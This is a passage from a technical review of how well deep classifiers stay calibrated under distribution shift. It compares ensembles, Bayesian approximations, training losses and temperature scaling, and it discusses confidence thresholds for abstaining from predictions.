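$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr],$$

the squared error minus the error that the network's own probabilities would lead one to expect. $D$ is positive for an overconfident network, zero for a calibrated one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average $\bar{p}$ of $K$ networks,

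$$D(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D(p_i) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}_i(p_i)\bigr],$$

where the variance is taken over the members' predictions for the same input. Averaging always lowers $D$ unless the members are identical, so an average of perfectly calibrated but different networks is underconfident.

On CIFAR-100, single ResNets were overconfident, with 70.8% accuracy and an ECE of 9.8%. Averaging them gave 78.4% and 5.9%. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging lowered the members' ECE to 2.1%, but the ensemble became underconfident, with an ECE of 13.2%. The 7.6-point gain in accuracy, which the averaged confidence did not reflect, accounts for more than half of that error. The Brier score still improved, from 0.396 to 0.331, and a single temperature fitted after averaging brought ECE down to 3.4%.

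Shift does not always remove the underconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which left them underconfident. On test images with Gaussian noise, single networks had an ECE of 6.6% and the ensemble 15.1%, although the ensemble was more accurate. Training on so few images is unusual, but strong augmentation is common. Averaging would probably also increase the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found in newer image networks in 2025, so an ensemble of them would need a larger shift than a single network to become calibrated.

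### Bayesian methods and ensembles under the same shift

Bayesian methods average the predictions from many settings of one network's weights, giving more influence to settings that fit the training data well. This distribution over weights is called the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so the methods approximate it. Dropout and variational inference are two ways to do this. The Laplace approximation places a bell curve around the trained weights, and SWAG fits one to the weights that a network passes through late in training.

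Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared these methods with ensembles. They also computed ECE without the absolute values, which reduces to the difference between accuracy and average confidence. The table gives this gap in points for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, with positive values for overconfidence:

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | Gap, clean | Gap, severity 5 | Change in gap |
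|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | 68.9% | +4.5 | +21.7 | 17.2 |
| Dropout | 92.7% | 62.9% | −0.7 | +14.1 | 14.8 |
| Variational inference | 89.8% | 58.4% | +4.6 | +26.8 | 22.2 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 69.6% | −4.2 | +1.2 | 5.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 73.3% | −0.3 | +7.5 | 7.8 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 94.0% | 72.8% | −9.9 | −8.2 | 1.7 |

The deep ensemble started out less overconfident than the single network, and its calibration degraded less than half as fast. Dropout mainly changed the initial level of overconfidence. The ensemble of SWAG networks had a high ECE on clean images, but its confidence fell almost exactly as much as its accuracy under shift, so its calibration error stayed nearly constant.

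On natural shifts, Seligmann and colleagues took networks that had already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on three WILDS sets. The test images came from new camera locations (iWildCam), other years (FMoW) and new experimental batches of cells (RxRx1). Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then ECE, in percent:

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8 / 14.0 | 51.8 / 35.3 | 8.3 / 26.2 |
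| Dropout | 71.0 / 13.8 | 51.5 / 34.9 | 8.3 / 28.8 |
| SWAG | 73.3 / 11.7 | 52.0 / 32.7 | 8.6 / 30.1 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 71.8 / 9.7 | 50.9 / 29.3 | 3.8 / 4.5 |
| Laplace, last layer | 69.4 / 5.3 | 37.1 / 44.9 | 1.0 / 9.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2 / 1.9 | 56.9 / 12.8 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 76.3 / 1.4 | 57.1 / 12.2 | 12.1 / 8.1 |

The two ensembles reduced the single network's ECE by 64% to 90% and were the most accurate methods in the table on all three sets. SWAG, which did well on corruptions, barely helped on FMoW and made calibration worse on RxRx1. Variational inference had a low ECE on RxRx1, but its accuracy there was less than half the single network's.

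The ensemble did not always slow the loss of calibration. On RxRx1, the single network's overconfidence rose from 23.2 points on familiar batches to 26.2 on new ones. The ensemble's overconfidence started much lower but rose by a similar amount, from 2.6 to 6.1.

The Laplace results conflict with *Laplace Redux* (2021), which found that the approximation was clearly better calibrated than a single network on WILDS and competitive with ensembles, especially on shifted data. Seligmann and colleagues attribute their weaker results mostly to the fact that *Laplace Redux* applied the approximation to already trained networks supplied by WILDS.

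Ensembles also failed on text. Seligmann and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments and to predict star ratings. An ensemble was no more accurate than its members and almost never better calibrated. The researchers suspect that members starting from the same pretrained weights end up with nearly the same solution, as in the common-errors case of the worked example. But their image ensembles also started from the same weights, apart from a new last layer, and improved a great deal. Both text tests used DistilBERT, so the cause could be specific to that model.

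### When Bayesian averaging loses accuracy

Averaging over the posterior can do worse under covariate shift than using one trained network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this to weights that the training data don't determine. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in almost every image. A weight attached to such a pixel multiplies zero, so it doesn't affect the training loss. Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which pushes this weight towards zero. In the Bayesian average, the weight keeps its prior, the distribution the researcher assumed before training.

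The difference appears only when those pixels stop being black. If noise sets 100 of them to 0.5, each first-layer unit in a sampled network receives a random extra input with a standard deviation $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$ times that of the prior. This input varies between sampled networks. The noise barely affects the single network because its weights on those pixels are close to zero. Photographs have no permanently black pixels, but neighbouring pixels tend to be nearly equal, so training barely constrains how a network weights the differences between them. Noise makes these differences large.

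Seligmann and colleagues evaluated an average of models sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that aims at the exact posterior. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 90.3% on clean images to 59.2% at severity 5, a loss of 31 points compared with 24 for the single network. The gap between confidence and accuracy changed less, from 6.8 points underconfident to 5.4 points overconfident, a shift of 12.2 points compared with 17.2 for the single network, because the average made more mistakes but was also less confident. The samples may not represent the true posterior well, since separate runs of the sampler disagreed with one another.

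Members of a deep ensemble avoid the problem because each is trained with weight decay. To avoid it in Bayesian networks, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary.

### Label smoothing, entropy regularisation and focal loss

Changing the training loss needs only one network. Let $p_k$ be the probability of class $k$ and $y$ the right class. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_y$. Three common alternatives are:

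$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p_y - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = -\log p_y + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the target that label smoothing spreads equally over all classes, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of entropy regularisation and focal loss. With two classes, the expected loss is lowest at these confidences:

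| Loss | If the answer is certain | If the answer is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 90% |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 95% | 86% |
| Entropy regularisation, $\beta = 0.1$ | almost 100% | 88% |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 100% | 69% |

Only the ordinary loss is proper. The others reward confidence below the true chance of being right, which offsets overconfidence but does not depend on whether an input is shifted.

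The tests fit this account. When Singh and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to the re-collected CIFAR-10.2, ECE rose by 11.5 points with standard training, 11.3 with entropy regularisation and 11.1 with focal loss. These two losses slightly lowered the starting level but left the decay almost unchanged. With label smoothing, ECE rose by only 7.4 points, but a network that starts underconfident shows a smaller rise even if it decays at the same rate. Consistent with this, Minderer and colleagues found that label smoothing lost its advantage under corruption once they applied temperature scaling.

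Training for lower confidence can also make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing cut AUROC, which measures this separation, by 15 to 20 points, depending on the network. On ImageNet, it cut AUROC by less than 2 points. Singh and colleagues link the difference to overfitting, which was much weaker on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, focal loss lowered ECE compared with standard training but worsened the Brier score from 0.496 to 0.512.

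### Rewarding uncertainty on wrong answers

Krishnan and Tickoo tried to lower confidence only where the network is wrong. They call a prediction certain if the entropy of its probabilities is below a threshold, and sort each training batch into four groups: right and certain ($n_{RC}$), right and uncertain ($n_{RU}$), wrong and certain ($n_{WC}$), and wrong and uncertain ($n_{WU}$). They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

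$$L = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{RU} + n_{WC}}{n_{RC} + n_{WU}}\right).$$

The penalty is 0.22 when 80 of 100 predictions are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, and 0.11 when 90 are.

Counts have no gradient, so training uses weighted sums. A wrong but certain prediction with confidence $p$ and entropy $u$ adds $(1-p)(1-\tanh u)$ to $n_{WC}$. With two classes, a mistake at 80% confidence adds about 0.11 and one at 99% adds about 0.01, if both are classed as certain. The most confident mistakes therefore add the least to the penalty, and the ordinary loss has to correct them.

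The table gives averages over 16 corruption types at severity 5, with ECE in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: Brier | ImageNet: ECE | ImageNet: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 31.5 | 0.785 | 19.4 | 0.964 |
| Temperature scaling | 19.9 | 0.697 | 16.0 | 0.945 |
| Deep ensemble | 16.1 | 0.639 | 8.8 | 0.888 |
| Variational inference | 23.9 | 0.702 | 11.9 | 0.922 |
| Variational inference with the penalty | 13.7 | 0.646 | 5.4 | 0.900 |

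With the penalty, variational inference had a lower ECE than the ensemble on both sets, but the ensemble kept a slightly better Brier score. The penalty also seems to slow the loss of calibration as corruption increases. On CIFAR-10, the plain network's ECE rose by 26.9 points from clean images to severity 5 without the penalty and by 19.8 points with it. The ECE at severity 5 was still 23.2% with the penalty, worse than with ordinary temperature scaling. Most of the main result therefore depends on combining the penalty with variational inference, which averaged 128 runs per image. These tests used only artificial corruptions.

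### Augmentation and batch normalisation

Training can also reduce the loss of accuracy under shift. AugMix shows a network several distorted mixtures of each image and penalises it if its predictions for them differ. The network then keeps more of its accuracy on distorted images, so its confidence needs to fall less to match, and calibration degrades more slowly. The benefit depends on how closely the distortions resemble the shift the network meets in use. Krishnan and Tickoo object that no training set can include the full range of such distortions. The 2025 study of frequency-aware gradient rectification supports their objection, as it found that AugMix networks were poorly calibrated on WILDS.

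Batch normalisation can be adjusted at test time to slow the loss of calibration under shift. Many image networks use it to standardise each internal feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. These come from the current batch of images during training and from stored training averages in use. If a darker scanner moves a feature's mean from 0 to 2, standardising with the stored averages passes that shift on to the next layer. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, instead computed the mean and standard deviation from each batch of test images, which needs no labels and removes part of the shift inside the network. This improved accuracy and calibration on corrupted images, but the results were mixed for pretrained networks and weaker on natural shifts.

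Batch normalisation's stored averages can matter on natural data too. Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the accuracy loss at the new hospital in Camelyon17 came from batch normalisation rather than from the new tissue images themselves. Recomputing the averages requires batches with a typical mix of classes. If a clinic sends a batch of only diseased scans, subtracting the batch mean removes part of what distinguishes them from healthy ones.

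## How the methods compare on eight natural shifts

Most tests of these methods come from the people who proposed them, and many use only artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues, who were not proposing a method, used the common training losses to train 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with natural shifts. They then applied the common post-hoc corrections and measured ECE and the Brier score on both in-distribution and shifted images.

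### Eight tasks and 420 models

| Task | Classes | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 kinds of animal | some subtypes of each kind | other subtypes |
| Entity30 | 30 broad categories | some subtypes of each category | other subtypes |
| iWildCam | 182 classes of wildlife photograph | some camera locations | other locations |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
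| Mammography (EMBED) | 4 grades of breast density | one scanner model | five other models, and a second image type from the first |
| Chest X-ray | disease or no finding | the CheXpert collection | the MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Retina | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | the EyePACS collection | two other collections |
| Camelyon17 | tumour or no tumour | three hospitals | two other hospitals |

Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from random weights on each of the eight tasks with each of five losses, which gives 240 networks. The losses were the ordinary one, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. They also fine-tuned foundation models with the same losses, which gives another 180 networks. The foundation models were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, plus BioMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, on the four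 medical tasks.

They count ten post-hoc methods. Four are basic corrections: temperature scaling, order-preserving isotonic regression, per-class isotonic regression combined with temperature scaling, and Kim and Kwon's energy-based method, which gives each input its own temperature. They fitted each one with and without adding texture photographs to the calibration set, equal in number to about 10% of the set. They also combined several of the corrections with density-aware calibration, which lowers confidence on inputs far from the training images. None of the corrections used data from the new distribution.

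### Single models

Adding textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and the Brier score and with every training loss. Plain temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent method and at least as good as the energy-based one. The textures helped whether or not they resembled the task's images, on mammograms as well as on photographs of animals. This is consistent with the textures mainly raising the temperature.

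Roschewitz and colleagues also tested whether the differences could be due to chance by ranking every combination of loss and correction on each pairing of architecture and task. Corrections with textures differed significantly from those without, but not from one another. The networks trained from scratch provide 48 pairings, but the six architectures on each task all face the same shift, so the evidence is closer to eight independent cases than to 48.

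Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammography, made some corrections worse on Camelyon17, and changed little on chest X-rays, Living17 and Entity30. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, which also uses Living17, offers a likely explanation for the last two. There, a score based on the distance to the nearest class centre did not separate new subtypes from familiar ones (AUROC 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). A network that learns only the broad class can give a new breed of dog nearly the same features as familiar breeds, and a distance-based correction then cannot detect that the breed is new. In another of the paper's tests, features pretrained on ImageNet raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.75, so density-aware calibration may work better on pretrained networks.

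The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than the networks trained from scratch, even when those networks had the energy-based correction with textures. Recalibration still helped the foundation models, and temperature scaling with textures had the best average of clean and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

Pretraining seems to matter more than size here. A vision transformer with DINOv2 pretraining was better calibrated than the same architecture trained from scratch, and among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues had found that larger networks were better calibrated under shift, but many of theirs were pretrained on very large datasets. Some of the advantage may also come from a milder shift, since the hundreds of millions of web images used for pretraining very probably include the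 animals that Living17 leaves out of its training set.

### Probabilities without a correction

Among the networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best uncorrected probabilities under shift. The combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six, and neither loss was as consistent alone. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training.

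Using both penalties lowers confidence more than using either alone. With two classes and the strengths used in the study, the expected loss for an answer that is right 90% of the time is lowest at a confidence of about 88% with either penalty and about 86% with both. Like the texture-based correction, the combination therefore lowers confidence whether or not an input is shifted. This is consistent with the measurements, in which networks trained with both penalties and no post-hoc correction did not differ significantly from networks with a texture-based correction. Once a network had a post-hoc correction, no loss consistently beat ordinary training. Developers who can recalibrate therefore gain little from a special loss, but those who can't should consider using both penalties.

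### The trade-off with clean data

On five tasks (Living17, Entity30, retina, chest X-ray and Camelyon17), methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on in-distribution data. The textures showed this most clearly. A simple calculation predicts it. Suppose that an ordinary correction leaves no error on clean data and leaves the classifier overconfident by $\Delta$ points on shifted data. A method that lowers confidence by a further $\delta$ points on every input then gives

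$$\text{ECE}_{\text{clean}} = \delta, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{shifted}} = |\Delta - \delta|.$$

For a shift that leaves 12 points of overconfidence:

| Confidence lowered by | Clean ECE | Shifted ECE | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 points | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| 12 points | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| 16 points | 16% | 4% | 10% |

Up to $\delta = \Delta$, the method only moves error from the shifted data to the clean data, and beyond that point both get worse. In this example, leaving confidence unchanged gives the lowest average error if fewer than half of the inputs will be shifted, and lowering it by the full 12 points is best if more than half will be.

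A method can do better than this only if it lowers confidence more on shifted inputs than on clean ones. Raising the temperature does so to some extent. With two classes, a small rise in $T$ lowers a confidence of $p$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is largest at a confidence of about 82% and approaches zero near 100%. Raising the temperature by 20% takes a confidence of 90% down to 86.2%, but one of 99% only to 97.9%. If a network is nearly always right on clean images and less sure of itself on shifted ones, textures therefore cost little on the former and help more on the latter. This may be why the trade-off was not equally clear on every task, though Roschewitz and colleagues did not test the idea.

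Other studies found the same trade-off with different methods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the Gaussian process layer halved overconfidence on cloudy satellite images but tripled ECE on clear ones, from about 3.6% to 10.8%. Kim and Kwon report that fitting a correction on noisy images, as Tomani and colleagues did in 2020, gave worse calibration on purely in-distribution data than no correction.

### Recalibrating before or after averaging

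Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles from random combinations of three trained models. Under shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than single models, whichever correction was used. Fitting a temperature to each member and then averaging always gave a lower ECE under shift than averaging first and fitting one temperature to the result. On clean data, averaging first was better on five tasks (Living17, Entity30, mammography, retina and chest X-ray).

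This is probably because an average of calibrated members is underconfident on clean data, as Rahaman and Thiery's formula implies. A temperature fitted after averaging removes this underconfidence, which would otherwise offset some of the overconfidence under shift. The study did not test this explanation.

Take again the three networks that are right on 95% of clean images and 70% of shifted ones, with half of their errors in common, but give them a raw confidence of 98%. The ensemble is then right on 97.3% of clean images and 78.0% of shifted ones:

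| Order | Fitted temperature | Confidence, clean | Error, clean | Confidence, shifted | Error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct each network, then average | 1.32 | 92.8% | 4.5 points too low | 83.9% | 5.9 points too high |
| Average, then correct | 1.03 | 95.4% | 1.9 points too low | 85.8% | 7.8 points too high |

Averaging the members' predictions has already lowered the ensemble's confidence, so it needs almost no further correction on clean data, and its fitted temperature is close to 1. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) reports this pattern for real networks on CIFAR-100, where the best temperature was consistently lower for the ensemble than for its members.

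Scaling "before" averaging can mean fitting a temperature to each member's own errors, as in the first row, or choosing one temperature that suits the whole ensemble and applying it to the members' logits. The second procedure gives nearly the same result as scaling the average. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found little difference between the two on CIFAR-100, and in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) the best temperatures for the two were almost identical. So the advantage under shift comes from fitting the temperature to the members' errors instead of the ensemble's, not from dividing the logits before averaging.

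Studies that evaluate ensembles mainly on unshifted data tend to recommend the opposite order, averaging before temperature scaling, as Rahaman and Thiery did in 2020. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) fits a temperature after averaging to correct underconfident ensemble forecasts of El Niño. In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022), temperature scaling before averaging was much worse than averaging alone on a data set of crack paths. These results agree with the unshifted-data half of the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues measured.

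Textures, which helped single models on every task, often hurt ensembles. They raised ECE under shift on retina, mammography and Camelyon17, and raised it even more on clean data, whether the correction came before or after averaging. Underconfidence would again explain this. If the members' disagreement has already lowered confidence to match the accuracy on shifted images, a higher temperature pushes it too low. But if the members make mostly the same errors, as they partly do in the example, the ensemble is still overconfident under shift and textures should help. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the published values cannot confirm that the ensembles on these three tasks had become underconfident.

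Training the members with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had a similar effect. Without any correction, these ensembles were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, but their clean ECE was worse on five. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each with its own ordinary temperature, gave the best results overall.

### Agreement with other comparisons

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, from August 2026, also finds that a correction fitted on familiar data helps under natural shift but leaves a large calibration error. For a 50-layer ResNet on Living17, temperature scaling reduced ECE on new subtypes from 27.6% to 19.6%. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own scale and offset, reduced it only to 25.3%, so more flexibility again did not help. Pretraining again helped but did not solve the problem. On 25 broad ImageNet categories, ECE rose by 19.2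 points from familiar to new subtypes when the model was trained from scratch, and by 12.8 points when it started from pretrained weights. More varied training data also helped, a remedy that Roschewitz and colleagues did not examine. With the number of images per class fixed, training on four subtypes of each class instead of one reduced the rise in ECE from 31 points to 23.

*Beyond Accuracy*, also from August 2026, gives weaker support to ensembles. It averaged five classifiers on top of the same frozen image encoder. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 2.6 points at severity 3 but raised it by 2.7 points at severity 5. The members differed only in their last layer, so they probably made mostly the same errors. Roschewitz and colleagues had only one network for each combination of architecture, loss and task, so their same-loss ensembles combined different architectures, which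 should make the errors more varied.

In the satellite study, the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images had a higher ECE than those pretrained on everyday photographs at every severity of all three corruptions, although the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images. Pretraining on images from the right field therefore does not guarantee better calibration under shift, which qualifies the advice to use foundation models. The ranking of the 16 encoders by clean ECE was also almost unrelated to their ranking at cloud severity 3 (rank correlation 0.07).

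### Limits of the 2025 study

Roschewitz and colleagues average their main results over six architectures, or over four or five foundation models, which would hide differences between architectures such as those in *Beyond Overconfidence*. Textures could worsen the calibration of a network that starts out underconfident, like the newer ImageNet models, even though they help the average network.

The averages also combine test sets of very different sizes. The six shifted mammography sets range from 498 to 108,369 images. With 15 equal-sized groups, a perfectly calibrated classifier that is right 75% of the time would have an ECE of about 6% by chance on 498 images, and about 3% on Living17's 1,700. This effect is unlikely to explain the main findings, because ECE and the Brier score agree, but small differences between methods mean little on sets this small.

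Roschewitz and colleagues used the same strengths of label smoothing and entropy regularisation on every task. They chose the strengths that gave the best average calibration on clean data, since in practice nobody can tune on a shift that has not happened yet. They picked the 10% share of textures, however, after seeing how different amounts affected both clean and shifted calibration on these same tasks, which made the test easier for textures. Using one share for all tasks leaves little room for overfitting, but a new task may need a different share.

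All eight tasks use images, and the advice on ensembles in particular may not apply to text. Seligmann and colleagues found that, on text, ensembles of a small language model were almost never better calibrated than their members.

Finally, the study includes no method that uses data from the new distribution. On four tasks, class frequencies change along with the images, and neither a temperature nor added textures can correct for the new frequencies. Unlabelled target data may also help a lot when the shift is large. On sketches of ImageNet classes, Dong and colleagues report that their method, which compares source and target inputs at each confidence level, often reduced ECE from over 55% to below 15%. That result comes from the method's own paper, and the method has to train with the target data, whereas a temperature can be fitted with textures before any target data is available.

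## What shift does to a confidence threshold for abstaining

Many systems use confidence to decide which inputs the classifier handles alone. The system answers when its confidence is above a threshold, say 90%, and passes every other input to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. Suppose a hospital runs such a system on 1,000 clean scans and then on 1,000 scans from a new scanner:

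| | Clean scans | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 600 | 450 |
| Accuracy of the answers | 96% | 78% |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 99 |
| Referred to a radiologist | 400 | 550 |

After the shift, the system answers 150 fewer scans but makes four times as many mistakes. If its confidences were calibrated, fewer than 45 of its 450 answers should be wrong. Confidence fell, so fewer scans passed the threshold, but it didn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

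A 90% threshold makes sense if a wrong answer is as bad as ten referrals. If a prediction has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is then as bad as $10(1-p)$ referrals on average, which is less than one referral only when $p$ is above 90%. The 24 wrong answers and 400 referrals on the clean scans are as bad as $24 \times 10 + 400 = 640$ referrals, and the 99 wrong answers and 550 referrals on the shifted scans are as bad as $99 \times 10 + 550 = 1{,}540$. Sending all 1,000 scans to the radiologist would mean 1,000 referrals, so after the shift the hospital would do better to switch the system off.

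### Calibration and ranking

How well a confidence threshold works depends on the classifier's calibration and, separately, on how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the difference between ranking and calibration with two invented models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but gives 60% confidence to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one, so its ECE is 40%. An investor who ignores Model B whenever its confidence is below 50% never loses money, whereas no threshold can filter out Model A's 5% of errors. But with a threshold of 90%, Model B would never answer. Ranking limits how far any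 threshold can reduce errors, and calibration determines whether a threshold of 90% has the effect the user intended.

Shift can damage both, as it did for the networks that Singh and colleagues tested on re-collected photographs.

### What a new temperature changes

With two classes and a gap $g$ between the logits, the confidence after temperature scaling is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

A two-class classifier's confidence rises with the gap $g$ between its two logits at any temperature $T$, so temperature scaling never changes how inputs rank by confidence. Changing $T$ only changes the gap needed to reach a given confidence threshold. With $T = 2$, a scan needs a gap of $2\ln 9 = 4.39$ to pass at 90%, which corresponds to a raw confidence of 98.8%.

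Whether this helps depends on the ranking. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 scans from the new scanner have a raw confidence above 98.8%. The table compares a case in which these 200 answers are better than the rest with one in which they are no better:

| | Answered | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Total cost in referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 450 | 78% | 99 | 1,540 |
| $T = 2$, most confident answers are better | 200 | 95% | 10 | 900 |
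| $T = 2$, most confident answers are no better | 200 | 78% | 44 | 1,240 |

In the first case, the correction makes the system worth using again. In the second, accuracy stays at 78% no matter how high the threshold is, so the hospital should refer every scan.

With more than two classes, a new temperature can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence. At $T = 1$, an input with logits 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 73.1%, and one with logits 2, 0 and 0 has 78.7%. At $T = 2$, the first has 62.0% and the second 57.6%. A higher temperature gives more weight to classes with low logits, and the second input has two of these close enough to the top logit to lower its confidence noticeably.

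Studies disagree about how much temperature scaling affects selective prediction. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but hardly improved selective prediction, while ensembles improved it most, because averaging can reorder the inputs by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against corrections that replace confidences with a few shared values, because a threshold can't separate inputs with equal confidence. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet networks on in-distribution data and found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC, by amounts they describe as large. AUROC tended to improve when the fitted temperature was below 1 and worsen when it was above 1. Since shift usually raises the best temperature, recalibrating for it may slightly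 worsen how networks with many classes rank inputs, but neither study tested this.

### Accuracy above each threshold

Ovadia and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted data against the confidence threshold, discarding test inputs whose confidence fell below it. If a classifier is calibrated, its accuracy on the remaining inputs is never lower than the threshold, apart from chance.

At high confidence, stochastic variational inference (SVI) was the most accurate method on rotated digits, while ensembles and dropout were the most accurate on blurred CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. The text task mixed familiar posts with posts on unfamiliar topics or with sentences from an unrelated collection. Ensembles did best there by a wide margin, while last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network.

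The hardest test used genetic sequences. The classifiers learned to assign sequences to ten classes of bacteria, with an accuracy of about 80% on familiar data. The test data also included sequences from 60 other classes. This is a harsher test than a change of scanner, because any answer on those sequences is wrong. Even with the best method, an ensemble, more than 35% of the answers that passed a 90% confidence threshold were wrong. Temperature scaling did better than the plain network but worse than dropout.

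Curves like these depend on accuracy as well as on the quality of the confidences. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) notes that on related curves, which plot the error rate against the share of inputs answered, an ensemble can do better than a single model just because it makes fewer mistakes, even if both are equally good at detecting them. This probably explains part of the ensembles' lead in the 2019 benchmark. A hospital choosing a system still benefits equally from fewer mistakes, whether they come from higher accuracy or from better confidences.

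### Accuracy against calibration when abstaining has a cost

Minderer and colleagues asked which of two models a user should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They assigned a fixed penalty to each wrong answer and a smaller one to each abstention, then compared the models' total penalties at many penalty ratios and abstention rates. In the main comparison, a large BiT network had a classification error 8 points lower than a small one, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The large network had the lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, whatever the penalty ratio.

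The same held for other pairs. A large vision transformer with an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7% beat a smaller one with 19.4% and 1.0%. Across families, a ResNeXt network was 3 points more accurate than a vision transformer whose ECE was 3 points lower, and the ResNeXt still did better in most practical settings. The results on ImageNet-R, a natural shift, were similar. Calibration outweighed accuracy in only a few cases, at very high abstention rates.

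However, this comparison is of little help with the hospital's problem. At a fixed abstention rate, both models abstain equally often and differ only in their number of wrong answers, which depends on accuracy and ranking. Dividing all the logits of a two-class model by ten would ruin its calibration but leave that number unchanged. A hospital with a fixed threshold of 90% doesn't control the abstention rate, so an overconfident model answers cases that the hospital would have preferred to refer.

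Accuracy isn't always the better guide, even at a fixed abstention rate. Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with a less accurate vision transformer on clean ImageNet. The transformer was more than 95% accurate whenever it classified fewer than half of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL never exceeded 95%, however few images it classified, so some of its most confident predictions must have been wrong. The best transformer among the 523 networks could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy. Minderer and colleagues mostly compared models within a family, where differences in ranking are probably smaller.

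### Selective prediction on shifted data

Later studies tested abstention under shift directly. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking, which would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs and answers a share $c$ of them, its best possible accuracy is

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

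A classifier that is right on 60% of the shifted scans could answer 450 of 1,000 without errors if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The system in the example gets 22% of those 450 wrong, so its error rate is 22 points higher than with a perfect ranking. On clean scans the gap is 4 points, provided the system is right on at least 60% of them.

Rabanser and Papernot found that this shortfall grew with the severity of corruption on CIFAR-10 images and also appeared on tissue images from a new hospital in Camelyon17. Abstaining therefore removed a smaller share of the mistakes it could have removed. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because when blur makes two classes indistinguishable, no confidence score can separate the correct guesses from the incorrect ones.

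*Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 encoders for satellite images and found a more extreme failure. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models still answered nearly every image. In the hospital example, the staff can at least see from the drop from 600 answers to 450 that something has changed. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses the share of inputs answered to test for shift. It computes a bound on that share that holds with high probability on in-distribution data, and treats a breach as a sign of shift. With 1,000 scans, a share of 60% varies by chance by only about 1.5 points, so a fall to 45% would be unmistakable. But the test can't detect a shift that lowers accuracy and leaves confidence unchanged, as with the sharp and grainy scans.

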